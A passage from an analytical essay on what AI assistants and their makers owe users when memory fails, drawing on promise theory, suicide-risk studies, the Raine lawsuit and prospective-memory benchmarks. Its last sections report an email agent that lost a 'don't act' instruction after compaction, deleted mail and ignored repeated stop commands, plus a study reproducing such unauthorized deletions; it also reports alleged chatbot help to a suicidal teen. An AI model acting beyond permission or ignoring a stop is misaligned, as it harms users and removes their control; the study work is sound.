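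Two features set Principle F apart. It requires performance, and Scanlon says that once the expectation exists, a warning is not always adequate protection, even if it comes before the other person has acted on that expectation. Principle F also applies when the other person would have acted the same way without the promise. Scanlon's example, as Pomona College tells it, is a man with an embarrassing secret who asks someone to promise not to reveal it. He changes no plans because of the promise, but he can still complain if the secret comes out. Ruth may likewise have acted no differently because of the assistant's promise. If so, breaking it causes her no loss under Principle L, but it is still wrong under Principle F.

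This obligation may seem strict for a chat product, but on Scanlon's account it is easy to avoid. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, explains that a speaker only has to qualify what she says, for example by adding that she may change her mind. This burden is slight compared with people's interest in assurance, which is mostly about the thing actually happening and only partly about peace of mind. An assistant could say, "I may not be able to see this conversation next time, so bring it up if you'd like to talk about it." That is less comforting, but it takes almost no effort.

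Lewinsohn (2021) argues in *Limited Assurance* that Principle F is too broad. His example is Jacob, a high school senior who calms his father's fears by explaining that he doesn't want to join the army because he opposes the war, has shin splints and has fallen in love. Jacob is sincere but promises nothing. When the relationship ends and he changes his mind about the war, he doesn't owe it to his father to stay at home, although he appears to have met all of the principle's six conditions. On this view, an assistant's "I'll remember that" might be just a sincere report of what its memory feature usually does.

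The objection seems right about Jacob, but it helps assistants less. Jacob gave reasons that his father could assess, and those reasons later changed, whereas the assistant gave Ruth only its word. Lewinsohn himself accepts that "I will" can make a promise in a suitable context, and a conversation about suicide is a fairly clear example. It is much more doubtful that "I'll remember that" makes a promise when a user has just mentioned liking jazz.

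Theories that base promises on expectations face another difficulty. Scanlon discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes him, and accepts that his next promise creates no obligation based on expectation. By the same reasoning, an assistant's promises would bind it less as its record got worse. Other theories avoid this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes David Owens's view that people want authority over what others do as well as information about what they will do. On this view, a promise gives Ruth the right to require the check-in, whether or not she expects it to happen.

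Critics also accuse Scanlon of arguing in a circle. Ruth has reason to trust a promise because it binds, but on his account it binds only once she trusts it. Pratt, in *Scanlon on Promising*, concludes that theories of this type end in a logical impasse. Scanlon replies that it is already wrong to try to give someone a false expectation, so a person who takes this seriously wouldn't promise without a settled intention to follow through. That gives the listener a reason to trust that doesn't depend on the promise already being binding. van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, adds that neither the trust nor the obligation has to come first in time, provided that all the conditions hold together. With an assistant, the circularity may not arise, because Ruth has seen the product bring up earlier conversations and so has an ordinary, mechanical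 reason to expect the check-in.

### A role of care

Some roles oblige people to look after another person's interests as they change, even without a specific promise. Daniel Markovits describes this duty in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*. Someone who contracts to walk a mile has to walk only that mile, but a fiduciary, such as a trustee, must walk a second if circumstances come to require it. People in such roles have to know the facts that the other person's interests depend on. An assistant that advises Ruth on antibiotics, or talks with her about suicide, seems to have taken on part of such a role, so somebody must make sure it has the facts the role requires.

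The main objection is paternalism. A fiduciary has to form her own opinion of what is good for the other person, and Markovits notes that fiduciaries are better at advancing people's interests than at helping them keep control of their own lives. Ruth only asked about a tooth, and she might resent an assistant that acted as her guardian without being asked and had kept a file on her since March.

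A limited role answers much of this. A pharmacist who asks about allergies before handing over an antibiotic exercises care without following the customer's life, and the duty ends when the customer leaves. Brown's account of public agencies also helps, because it includes responsibilities that an agency has simply taken on, and allows that a private organisation might sometimes be in a similar position. The assistant took on a responsibility that lasted beyond the conversation when it offered to check in, but not when it only explained how to pack a first-aid kit.

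A limited role therefore more often supports a duty to ask than a duty to remember. In May, the assistant could ask about allergies, but a question may not be an adequate substitute for remembering what Ruth said in April. It would be strange and intrusive to ask everyone with a toothache about suicidal thoughts, so the assistant would need memory to notice that the painkillers are dangerous for her in particular.

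### Honesty

Reliance and promises concern what someone will do later, but honesty also covers what Ruth believes about the assistant now. The argument from honesty is that nobody should lead her to believe something false about what the assistant knows. If the assistant mentions her job and keeps to her preferred style just before answering a question about antibiotics, it suggests that it has consulted what it knows about her. If its memory doesn't include her allergy, she may wrongly believe that it has taken her allergies into account, so somebody should prevent or correct that belief.

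People often mislead with true statements. A receptionist who reads a patient's name and address from her file, and then tells her that a medicine is fine, implies that the file contains nothing against it. The company behind the assistant decided that replies should use personal details in this way, so it bears some responsibility for the false conclusion Ruth naturally drew, even if every remembered detail was true.

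This argument can't establish a duty to remember, because an assistant that says "I have no record of any allergies, but my notes may be incomplete" is honest, whatever it has lost. A duty of honesty also does little to cover a promise made in good faith. In a 2012 ruling quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a US federal court in Maryland held that a statement about one's future conduct counts as misrepresentation only if the speaker already intends not to carry it out. "I'll remember that" is false from the start if the user has switched memory off. If the system saves a note and loses it a month later, the statement may have been honest, and the complaint has to rest on reliance or on the promise.

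Scanlon's Principle M, against manipulation, covers a worse form of dishonesty. It forbids getting people to act by leading them to expect something in return that one does not intend to give, when one can foresee that they will lose significantly as a result. A company would come close to violating this principle if it urged users to confide in an assistant by advertising recall that it did not intend to provide.

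### The model, the company and the business in between

A language model is unlikely to owe any of this. Principle F refers repeatedly to what the promisor knows and intends, and a model probably lacks knowledge and intentions in the required sense. Even if it has them, it would need to be around later to answer for what it owes. The model keeps nothing between conversations, the company may have replaced it with a newer one by May, and it can't compensate Ruth or repair its own memory store.

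The company can do these things. Organisations routinely owe what earlier people promised on their behalf. In *Feinberg v. Pfeiffer Co.* (1959), another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a firm's board offered a long-serving employee a pension starting whenever she chose to retire. She retired some time later, and a new management refused to pay, but the court made the firm do so. A company that changes its assistant's model seems to have no better excuse than a firm that changes its management.

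But the duties don't all transfer to the company equally well. A company can breach Principles D and L through negligence, even if nobody on its staff has heard of Ruth. Principle F requires mutual knowledge between promisor and promisee, and nobody at the company knew that the assistant had offered to check in. So nobody seems to be bound by the promise, because the model can't owe anything and the company didn't make it.

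One solution is to treat the assistant's words as the company's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot had given about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which is closer to reliance than to promise. The other solution is to drop the promise and argue that the company must take due care because it knows its assistants make such statements, whatever the exact rate at which they lose them. This argument is safer but gives Ruth less, because the company could satisfy it by training the assistant not to offer check-ins, or by telling her that this one will not happen.

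Many businesses build their assistants on another company's model, and each company should be responsible for what it controls. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant that keeps nothing between visits. The pharmacy decides what text to send with each request, so it has to make sure the assistant asks about allergies and doesn't claim to know returning customers. But suppose the model's developer supplies a feature that compacts long conversations, and doesn't warn the pharmacy that it can lose details. If the feature drops a customer's allergy halfway through a conversation, much of the fault is the developer's, because the pharmacy had no way of knowing it needed to guard against this.

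This means the model has tasks to do but doesn't itself owe users anything. It should ask for facts that its advice depends on, and avoid saying "I'll remember that" when the information won't be saved. If it fails to do so, the company can't excuse itself by blaming the model, because training and testing the model were part of the care the company owed users.

### Three users

The grounds lead to the same conclusion about some users and sharply different conclusions about others. Three cases to compare are a user the company has clearly warned that the assistant keeps nothing, a user who mentions her allergy and hears the assistant say "I'll remember that," and a user who has never thought about memory.

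| Ground | Warned that nothing is kept | Told "I'll remember that" | Never thought about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | No duty, unless later behaviour undermines the warning | Keep the fact, or prevent the loss some other way | Doubtful, because she may have no expectation |
| Promise | No duty | Keep the fact, unless she agrees otherwise | No duty |
| Role of care | Ask for whatever the advice depends on | Ask if the fact is missing | Ask for whatever the advice depends on |
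| Honesty | Make sure the warning is true | Say it only if it is true, and correct it if the fact is lost | Don't suggest fuller recall than exists |

A warning removes most of the duties based on expectations, but it has to be accurate. "Nothing is kept" would be false if a chat adds nothing to memory but the company stores a copy for 30 days. A warned user can still come to harm if she forgets to mention her allergy when she asks about amoxicillin, and only the role of care gives the assistant a reason to ask whether she has any allergies.

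Suppose the system loses the note about the user who heard "I'll remember that", and the assistant asks about allergies before it answers. She tells it. The assistant has acted with care and prevented harm, but the promise is still broken, assuming it was one. This hardly matters for an allergy. It matters more when the remembering was itself the point, as with the offer to check in, because that promise was meant largely to spare Ruth from having to explain April again.

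The hardest case is the user who never thought about memory, as Ruth probably hadn't when she mentioned penicillin in March. If she leaves it out in May because she vaguely assumes that the assistant knows, she is relying on the assistant. If it simply doesn't occur to her, she would have left it out with an assistant that had no memory, and the memory feature made no difference. Theories based on expectations have a known weakness with people like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nick Leonard objects that such theories exclude small children and people with severe cognitive limitations, who can't form the required expectations but can still be owed fidelity. Ruth differs from them in that she could form an expectation but hasn't. The company can't tell why she left the penicillin out, but an assistant that asks about allergies whenever someone asks about antibiotics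 protects her in both cases.

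## When a risk disclosure is forgotten

An assistant that has forgotten Ruth's allergy can ask about it again, because her answer in May will be the same as it would have been in March. What she said in April is harder to recover, because by May she may feel better or worse, and a conversation about a tooth gives her little reason to mention it. Both remarks are risk disclosures, meaning statements that bear on a serious danger to the user or to others, but the assistant needs to remember them in different ways.

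### Allergies and suicidal thoughts

"Allergic to penicillin" is a good note because it is either true or false, usually stays that way for years, and matters equally to every question about amoxicillin. The main dangers are that the note disappears, as it did from the compressed caches in Zhu and colleagues' allergy study, or that nobody removes it after a clinic has ruled out the allergy.

"Suicidal" is a poor note because it presents a changing state as a fixed trait. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes a spectrum of risk that includes a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, planning, intent, preparation and an attempt. People move along it in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation, so the assistant can't know from a note made in April how Ruth is in May. But the history still matters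 after the crisis has passed, because the strongest predictor of suicide is past behaviour, particularly earlier attempts and self-harm.

A usable note needs a date, Ruth's own words as far as possible, and what happened next. It might read: "In April, said she had thought of suicide. A week later, said things were a little better. Had told nobody else." Even a note like this is only a reason to find out how she is now. Clinicians likewise make a fresh assessment, often with a structured tool such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale.

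The date also affects how the assistant should read later requests. Most people who ask about strong painkillers and a bad tooth want pain relief. If Ruth had talked about suicide the week before, she might be asking about a means of suicide, and Saltz and Leibowicz list access to lethal means among the risk factors. If she had talked about it ten years ago and been well since, she would probably be asking about her tooth.

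### Lost, unconnected and mishandled facts

The assistant can fail Ruth in May in three ways. It may have nothing about April in its context window. It may read the note about April but still treat the painkillers as a purely dental matter. Or it may make the connection but respond badly, for example by giving her a hotline number and then answering as though nothing were wrong, or by refusing to talk about her tooth at all.

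Better storage fixes only the first of these problems, and a model that responds badly to people in distress may do more harm if it identifies more of them. The distinction also matters for responsibility, because "the assistant didn't know" is an excuse only if the fact was lost. Even then, the company has to explain why it took no precautions.

### Noticing a disclosure in a long conversation

A system can't keep a disclosure it never recognised. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, tested whether models get worse at recognising suicidal thoughts as a conversation goes on. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan before collecting the results. They inserted 400 clinician-checked statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, into five psychotherapy transcripts and three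 synthetic ones, after 0 to 200 speaker turns. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then judged whether each statement expressed suicidal thoughts.

The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged statements that really were suicidal, with recall (R), the share of suicidal statements that were flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, someone who flags 90 of 100 suicidal statements and also flags 20 harmless ones has a recall of 0.90, a precision of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.86. The clinicians also averaged an F1 of 0.86, both at the start of a transcript and after 200 turns. The models' scores fell with depth in every model family. Larger and newer models did better but also declined. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns.

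In tests of twelve leading models, over as many as 1,500 turns, the drop depended on the content of the earlier conversation as well as its length, and it was largest when that content was adversarial. Repeating the instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in the therapy transcripts, recovering 89% of the loss, and by 0.08 in the adversarial setting, recovering 38%. These figures suggest original losses of roughly 0.13 and 0.21, though medians don't divide exactly. The models seem to retain much of their ability to spot a suicidal statement after a long therapy conversation, and a product could easily repeat the instructions to help them use it.

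These results are fairly encouraging about the best models, but the task was easier than the one an assistant faces with Ruth. Kalinich and colleagues gave the models the suicidal statement and told them what to look for. An assistant has to notice the remark while discussing insomnia and, a month later, see why it matters to a question that contains no suicidal statement.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

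OpenAI has built a separate kind of memory for this problem, called safety summaries. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short, factual notes on earlier signs of serious danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biological and cyber risks. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps it only for a limited time. The company separates the notes from personalisation and long-term memory, so they shouldn't affect ChatGPT's everyday suggestions.

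Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much of the past might be relevant and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to this context by calming the situation, withholding dangerous details or pointing to safer alternatives. The design therefore addresses all three kinds of failure. The summary keeps the fact from being lost, and the training is meant to help the model connect it to a later request and respond well.

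OpenAI tested the changes on difficult cases that it had designed to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The improvements across conversations are the most relevant to Ruth, but they are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no absolute rates. A rise from 10% to 14% and one from 70% to 97% are both improvements of about 39%, but the second system would be much safer to rely on. Because no rate can exceed 100%, the figures do limit how well ChatGPT could have done before. If they are relative gains, the earlier rate of safe responses was at most 72% for suicide and self-harm (1 ÷ 1.39) and 66% for harm to others (1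 ÷ 1.52). If they are gains in percentage points, the limits are 61% and 48%. So before the change, the model failed in more than a quarter of these deliberately hard cases, and possibly in most of them.

OpenAI also doesn't specify the retention period beyond "a limited time", which could mean a week or a year. Ruth asks her question about a month after her disclosure, so the note might no longer exist by then. Her allergy isn't covered in any case, because it falls outside the three subjects.

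In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI doesn't say who or what gave the scores, or how they were distributed. An average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries have a trivial slip, or that five in six are perfect and one in six gets the lowest score. The high relevance score makes the lower accuracy score more worrying, since any error is likely to concern the user's safety.

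A small change in the wording of such a note can greatly change how the model responds. If "thought of suicide" became "attempted suicide", Ruth would get guarded answers to ordinary questions about medicines. A system might also attribute her brother's crisis to her, or record a novelist's murder plot as a threat. Errors that understate a risk are at least as dangerous. A note that a user "discussed suicide for a story", when she was describing herself, could make the model less cautious. Users can at least sometimes correct notes made for ordinary memory, but a mistake in a note they can't see may last until the note expires.

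OpenAI also checked whether adding the safety context had side effects. The quality of everyday chats stayed broadly the same, and users showed no meaningful preference for replies with or without the context. This is reassuring about requests for recipes or homework help, but less informative about borderline requests, such as a question about painkillers from someone who talked about suicide last month and now just has a toothache.

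### Timing and omission after a crisis

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed test of what assistants do with a remembered crisis. It examines whether an assistant's support suits a person's state as that state changes over the following weeks. The study used simulated users because testing this on people in crisis would be dangerous.

The researchers began with real chat histories donated by 22 people. Each history covered at least six months, and the median was 364 sessions per person. A language model extracted facts about each person's life and arranged them into stages that a simulated user could talk through. They then varied each user's health literacy (two levels), general tone (six) and tone when discussing health (six), which gave 22 × 2 × 6 × 6 = 1,584 simulated users. Three human reviewers, who didn't know that some of the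 messages were real, judged 87.9% of the simulated messages and 88.0% of the real ones to be faithful to the user's profile.

Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant based on Gemma 4-31B, an open-weight Google model. The assistant's memory imitated that of commercial products, as far as outsiders have worked it out. It had stored facts about the user, dated summaries of recent chats, and tools for adding and removing notes. Each run had three versions. The control had no crisis. In the other two, the researchers inserted a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. The user never mentioned it again in one version and came back to it between one and three times in the other. Three kinds of crisis and three versions for each of the 1,584 users made 14,256 simulations.

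To judge timing, Min and colleagues placed the user in one of four states: in acute crisis, settling, open to next steps, or rebuilding. They also sorted the assistant's advice into three types, according to whether it offered immediate relief, a link to continuing support, or long-term care. Advice is premature if it runs ahead of the user's state and she hasn't asked for it, with an exception for some safety-critical advice. It lags if she has shown that she is ready for more. Urging someone in the middle of a panic attack to commit to months of therapy would be premature, while offering a breathing exercise to someone who wants help finding a therapist would lag. The rates are:

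premature rate = premature advice turns / all advice turns

lagging rate = lagging advice turns / advice turns while the user is open or rebuilding

The denominators differ, so the two rates can't be added together or compared directly.

About 21% of the advice was premature when users never mentioned the crisis again, compared with 15% when they returned to it. To test whether the crisis itself made the timing worse, the study also compared the turns after it with similar calm stretches of the same conversations. Premature advice was about three times as common after a crisis as in the calm stretches (7.4% against 2.3%), and the rate was higher after a crisis for each of the 22 users.

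Premature advice was most common when recovery had stalled, meaning that the user showed strong distress and then withdrew. In those conversations, 18% of the advice was premature, compared with 10% when recovery was going well. Users whose recovery has stalled are probably the least able to act on a list of next steps. The assistant did better with users who claimed to be fine but showed signs of lingering distress. When their crisis had involved suicidal thoughts, almost none of the advice they received was premature, so the assistant apparently didn't simply accept that they were fine. Tone had a smaller effect. Users who sounded upset received advice in 65% of turns, compared with 69% to 73% for other tones, and received more questions and affirmations.

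An omission is support that the clinicians on the project considered necessary and the assistant left out of a session:

| Measure | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging advice, user never returned to the crisis | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| Lagging advice, user returned to it | 21% | 17% | 26% |
| Sessions with an omission, user never returned to it | 59% | 61% | 83% |
| Sessions with an omission, user returned to it | 31% | 38% | 67% |

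The reductions in lagging advice were not statistically significant, but the overall reduction in omissions was. The most common omissions were failing to follow up and failing to suggest or help make a plan for what to do next. At least one thing the clinicians recommended appeared in 69% of sessions. Plainly harmful or unhelpful behaviour appeared in only about 2%, so a test that checked only for bad replies would have given this assistant an excellent score.

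The assistant did much better when the user reopened the subject, which suggests that it relied on the user to do so. Ruth asks about her tooth and doesn't mention April, so her case is closer to the condition with more omissions. But the omission rate counts both assistants that had lost their record of the crisis and assistants that had a note about it and said nothing, so it can't show how much a better memory store would help.

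The study also tested only one mid-sized model, language models did most of the grading, and the researchers chose how often each pattern of recovery occurred. No real person's wellbeing was at stake or measured. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT or Claude. The better-supported finding is that an assistant with memory can avoid almost every obviously bad reply and still leave out the follow-up a clinician would expect.

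### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at 16. The case is ongoing, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The parents allege that ChatGPT had ample warning, not that it forgot what Adam had said.

The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed on behalf of Adam's parents, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. The parents allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They also allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". Yet OpenAI's moderation system allegedly gave the last image he sent, which showed preparations for suicide, a score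 of 0% for self-harm risk.

If that is right, it is a clear example of an unconnected fact. A system that scores each image separately can miss what months of earlier messages would have made obvious. The flags may also have been stored in company logs that the model writing the replies couldn't access.

In the parents' account of the final conversation, ChatGPT mishandled the risk. They allege that it answered Adam's practical questions, told him it knew what he was asking, and mentioned the date he had given for his suicide. On their account, the model had made the connection, wherever it got the date, but presented his wish to die as understandable instead of trying to keep him safe. Even an accurately remembered plan is a poor guide to when someone is in danger, since Adam died within hours of that conversation and the date he had given was in August, more than three months away.

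In OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit, its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, Claims Journal (2025) reported. They also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that people he reached out to had ignored him. In a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI blamed any harm at least partly on his "misuse" of the product. It also pointed out that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing and objected that it faulted Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

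The figure of more than 100 referrals, if accurate, matters to causation, but it also weakens any suggestion that ChatGPT failed to detect the danger. The dispute is then partly about whether referrals are enough when the person keeps coming back and says that nobody has listened. Other families are raising related questions. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits in October.

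Axios' *Study*, a news report from August 2026, describes more than 50,000 conversations that the nonprofit Transluce simulated between chatbots and users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. A single reply might urge the user to seek support and also supply the note.

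An assistant can also mishandle a disclosure by withdrawing from the conversation. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, and rate 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, a fully open model. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. The study tested only one model, which is now old, but an assistant with memory that followed the same pattern would treat a returning user worse because it remembered what she had disclosed.

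### The case against carrying these facts forward

False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of every million users are in serious danger, and a system correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 people who are in danger and 9,990 who aren't, so only about one flag in twelve is right. Even skilled clinicians can't predict suicide with any certainty. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

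A saved note can make a false alarm last longer. An assistant that misreads a dark joke may then respond warily for weeks instead of spoiling a single conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz report that mental health professionals debate whether to assign risk levels at all, because a "high-risk" label can stay with someone who is no longer in acute distress and expose them to needless harm. A "low-risk" label can be just as misleading if the person hasn't said what they are thinking.

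People may also stop confiding in the assistant. Judd and colleagues note that many turn to chatbots because they seem private and free of stigma, and that people who feel stigmatised may refuse to disclose their illness to anyone. Some avoid crisis lines because they fear a call will lead to involuntary hospitalisation. If users learn that a remark about suicide will affect later conversations, some won't mention suicidal thoughts at all, and the assistant can't help them even when they need it. Users will be more afraid if a note might lead to someone else being told. OpenAI already sends some safety notifications to parents, and in February 2026 it planned to let adults name a trusted contact to be notified when they might need support.

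Min and colleagues warn against treating their omission rates as a reason to intervene more by default, since some people have chosen not to revisit a painful experience and may not welcome a check-in.

These are good arguments against labels, long retention and drastic responses, but they are weaker against a dated note that leads to a question. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the assistant does next. Refusing to discuss pain relief or alerting a relative is harmful. A gentle question does much less harm, and Judd and colleagues cite clinical research which found that asking about suicide doesn't put the idea into people's heads and may reduce suicidal thinking. In the illustration above, eleven people would get an unnecessary question for each one who needed it. That seems acceptable if the question is kind and the assistant goes on to help with the tooth.

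Litman's estimate covers everyone at high risk over a couple of years, but the base rate also changes when the request itself is relevant. The assistant needs to notice that Ruth, who recently spoke of suicide, has a box of strong painkillers and is asking about taking them. It can do this without predicting whether she will die by suicide. It could say, "Before we talk about the painkillers, you told me in April that you'd been thinking about suicide. How are things now?" It could then suggest safer ways to manage the pain until Monday. As a model for this modest role, Saltz and Leibowicz describe suicide-prevention "gatekeepers", who are ordinary people trained to ask a direct question, persuade someone to accept help and refer her to it.

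The worry that people will confide less if they know an assistant will remember is harder to answer, because neither OpenAI's tests nor Min and colleagues' simulations measured this. Keeping the notes secret wouldn't solve the problem, because users who discovered them would have even more reason to stay silent. If disclosure fell sharply, carrying these facts forward could lead to more deaths than it prevented. But forgetting can also discourage people from confiding. Ruth told the assistant something in April that she had told nobody else, and if she has to start again each time, she may decide not to.

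## When a commitment or standing instruction is lost

A commitment is an assistant's statement that it will do, remember or avoid something later, such as "I'll check in with you about this next time". A standing instruction, such as "ask me before you delete anything", comes from the user and holds until she withdraws it. Both concern what the assistant should do, whereas Ruth's allergy is a fact about her.

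Both depend on what psychologists call prospective memory, the ability to recall an intention at the right moment without a prompt. An assistant might answer correctly if Ruth asked what it had promised her, but fail to mention the promise when she writes about her tooth.

Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, use four steps from research on human memory: forming an intention, retaining it, noticing when to act on it, and carrying it out. In their example, a user asks an assistant to share her slides after approval. A later discussion about revisions concerns the same slides, but the assistant shouldn't share them yet. It should share them when an approval notice arrives, even if nobody repeats the request, and it should do so only once.

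### Why search handles promises badly

Search depends on resemblance, and a question about amoxicillin and a tooth doesn't resemble a promise to ask how someone is feeling.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model brings up a relevant detail from earlier in a conversation without being asked. In each of its 1,265 tasks, the user mentions something early on, such as a cello in the trunk of a car, and much later writes a harmless message such as "I've arrived," at which point the model should mention the cello. In three of the five categories, the earlier and later messages share no content words in over 94% of tasks. GPT-4.1 got 60% of the tasks right when it could read the whole conversation, and 52% when it had to rely on a search for similar passages.

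GPT-4o had more trouble raising the earlier fact unprompted than storing it. When asked directly about the fact, it answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. But its success rate at raising the fact unprompted fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest. The exception was a category about users' own rules, where the rate stayed at about 90% and the later message usually repeats words from the rule.

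Users can make a reminder more likely by explicitly asking for one. In tasks about things whose state had changed, like the cello, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 57% to 100% when the user had added a line such as "give me a heads-up if I forget". But across all the tasks, its rate fell from 73% to 37% when the later message also contained an unrelated request. Ruth's message in May contains a request, so the assistant may answer it and overlook what she said earlier.

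GPT-5.2 with high reasoning did much better, scoring 98% without a competing request and 92% with one. But it also reminded people too often, responding correctly in only 44% of control cases where the user had already dealt with the risk. An assistant like this would probably remember to check in with Ruth, but it might keep checking in after she asked it to stop.

### Four broken promises

Promises fail in several ways, and users can't detect all of them equally easily.

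- *"I'll remember that", when nothing was saved.* The user may never find out. If she does, it will probably be because the assistant got something wrong.
- *"I'll get back to you tomorrow", when no mechanism exists.* A model produces text only when a program sends it a request. Without a scheduler or some other trigger, nothing will start it tomorrow. The user finds out when nobody writes to her.
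- *A real reminder that fails.* The product stored the reminder, but it went off at the wrong time, or the user had moved the appointment and the system kept the old date.
- *A standing instruction lost in compaction.* The agent carries on with the task under a summary that leaves out the rule. The user finds out when the agent breaks it.

The first two statements were unreliable from the start, but the last two failures can happen even when an assistant had good reason to expect success.

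### Tests of delayed tasks

Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, adapted a test that psychologists use on people, called Virtual Week. A model goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any of 81 delayed tasks is due, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens in a portal. Some cues appear only if the model decides to check its email or another source. The score is again F1, with wrong actions counted as false alarms. Eight models took the test with different kinds of help:

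| Help given to the model | Average F1 | Wrong actions, eight models combined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 199 |
| A to-do list that the model keeps itself | 62.8% | 134 |
| Periodic prompts to check for cues, which the model can switch on | 65.1% | 178 |
| Automatic prompts every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 |

GPT-5.4 achieved the best single result with any of these, 79.1%, using the optional prompts. Frequent automatic prompts helped the models find more of the hidden cues, but also led them to act when nothing was due. No kind of help raised the models' average above 50% on tasks carried over from an earlier day, like Ruth's promise, or on tasks that the user had rescheduled, cancelled or changed.

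The to-do list helped very little, so it matters how a list works. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) describes a list in which each entry has a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). The model interprets the text, while ordinary program code tracks the status and compares exact times. On the same simulated week, this list raised DeepSeek-Chat's score from 67.7% to 82.9%. The model also missed none of the tasks from earlier days, but there were only seven of them, so that result is limited evidence.

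In Zhao and Wu's study, six retrieval-based memory systems made DeepSeek-Chat worse, with scores between 46.5% and 58.3%. Bei and colleagues found the opposite on the same test: simple retrieval raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 52% to 66%. Their own system, which also keeps pending intentions separate from ordinary memories, reached 76%. The results may differ because the two studies gave their models different amounts of starting history. Zhao and Wu's version without a memory store could still read the ongoing dialogue, so retrieved notes had less to add and were more likely to confuse it. Both studies found that a dedicated record of intentions worked better than retrieval alone, but they used the same single week of synthetic data, and each team was testing its own system.

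### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known case of a lost instruction involves Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she gave OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own computer, access to her email. According to the account Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked in a small test inbox. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction.

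The agent began deleting her email. Screenshots show that at 6:00 PM she asked what it was doing, and that she told it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It kept running commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Fortune (2026) reported that she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it and called the episode a "rookie mistake". Fortune also reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted a large part of it.

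Yue herself attributed the failure to compaction, but she wasn't certain. When another user suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all she could find but might have missed something. The loss of the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages. Perhaps it didn't read them until it had finished what it was doing, but whatever the reason, she couldn't rely on a message to stop it.

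### What compaction does to instructions

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and a simulated inbox. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until she said so. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything without permission before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message such as "continue" prompted it to carry on, and it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions.

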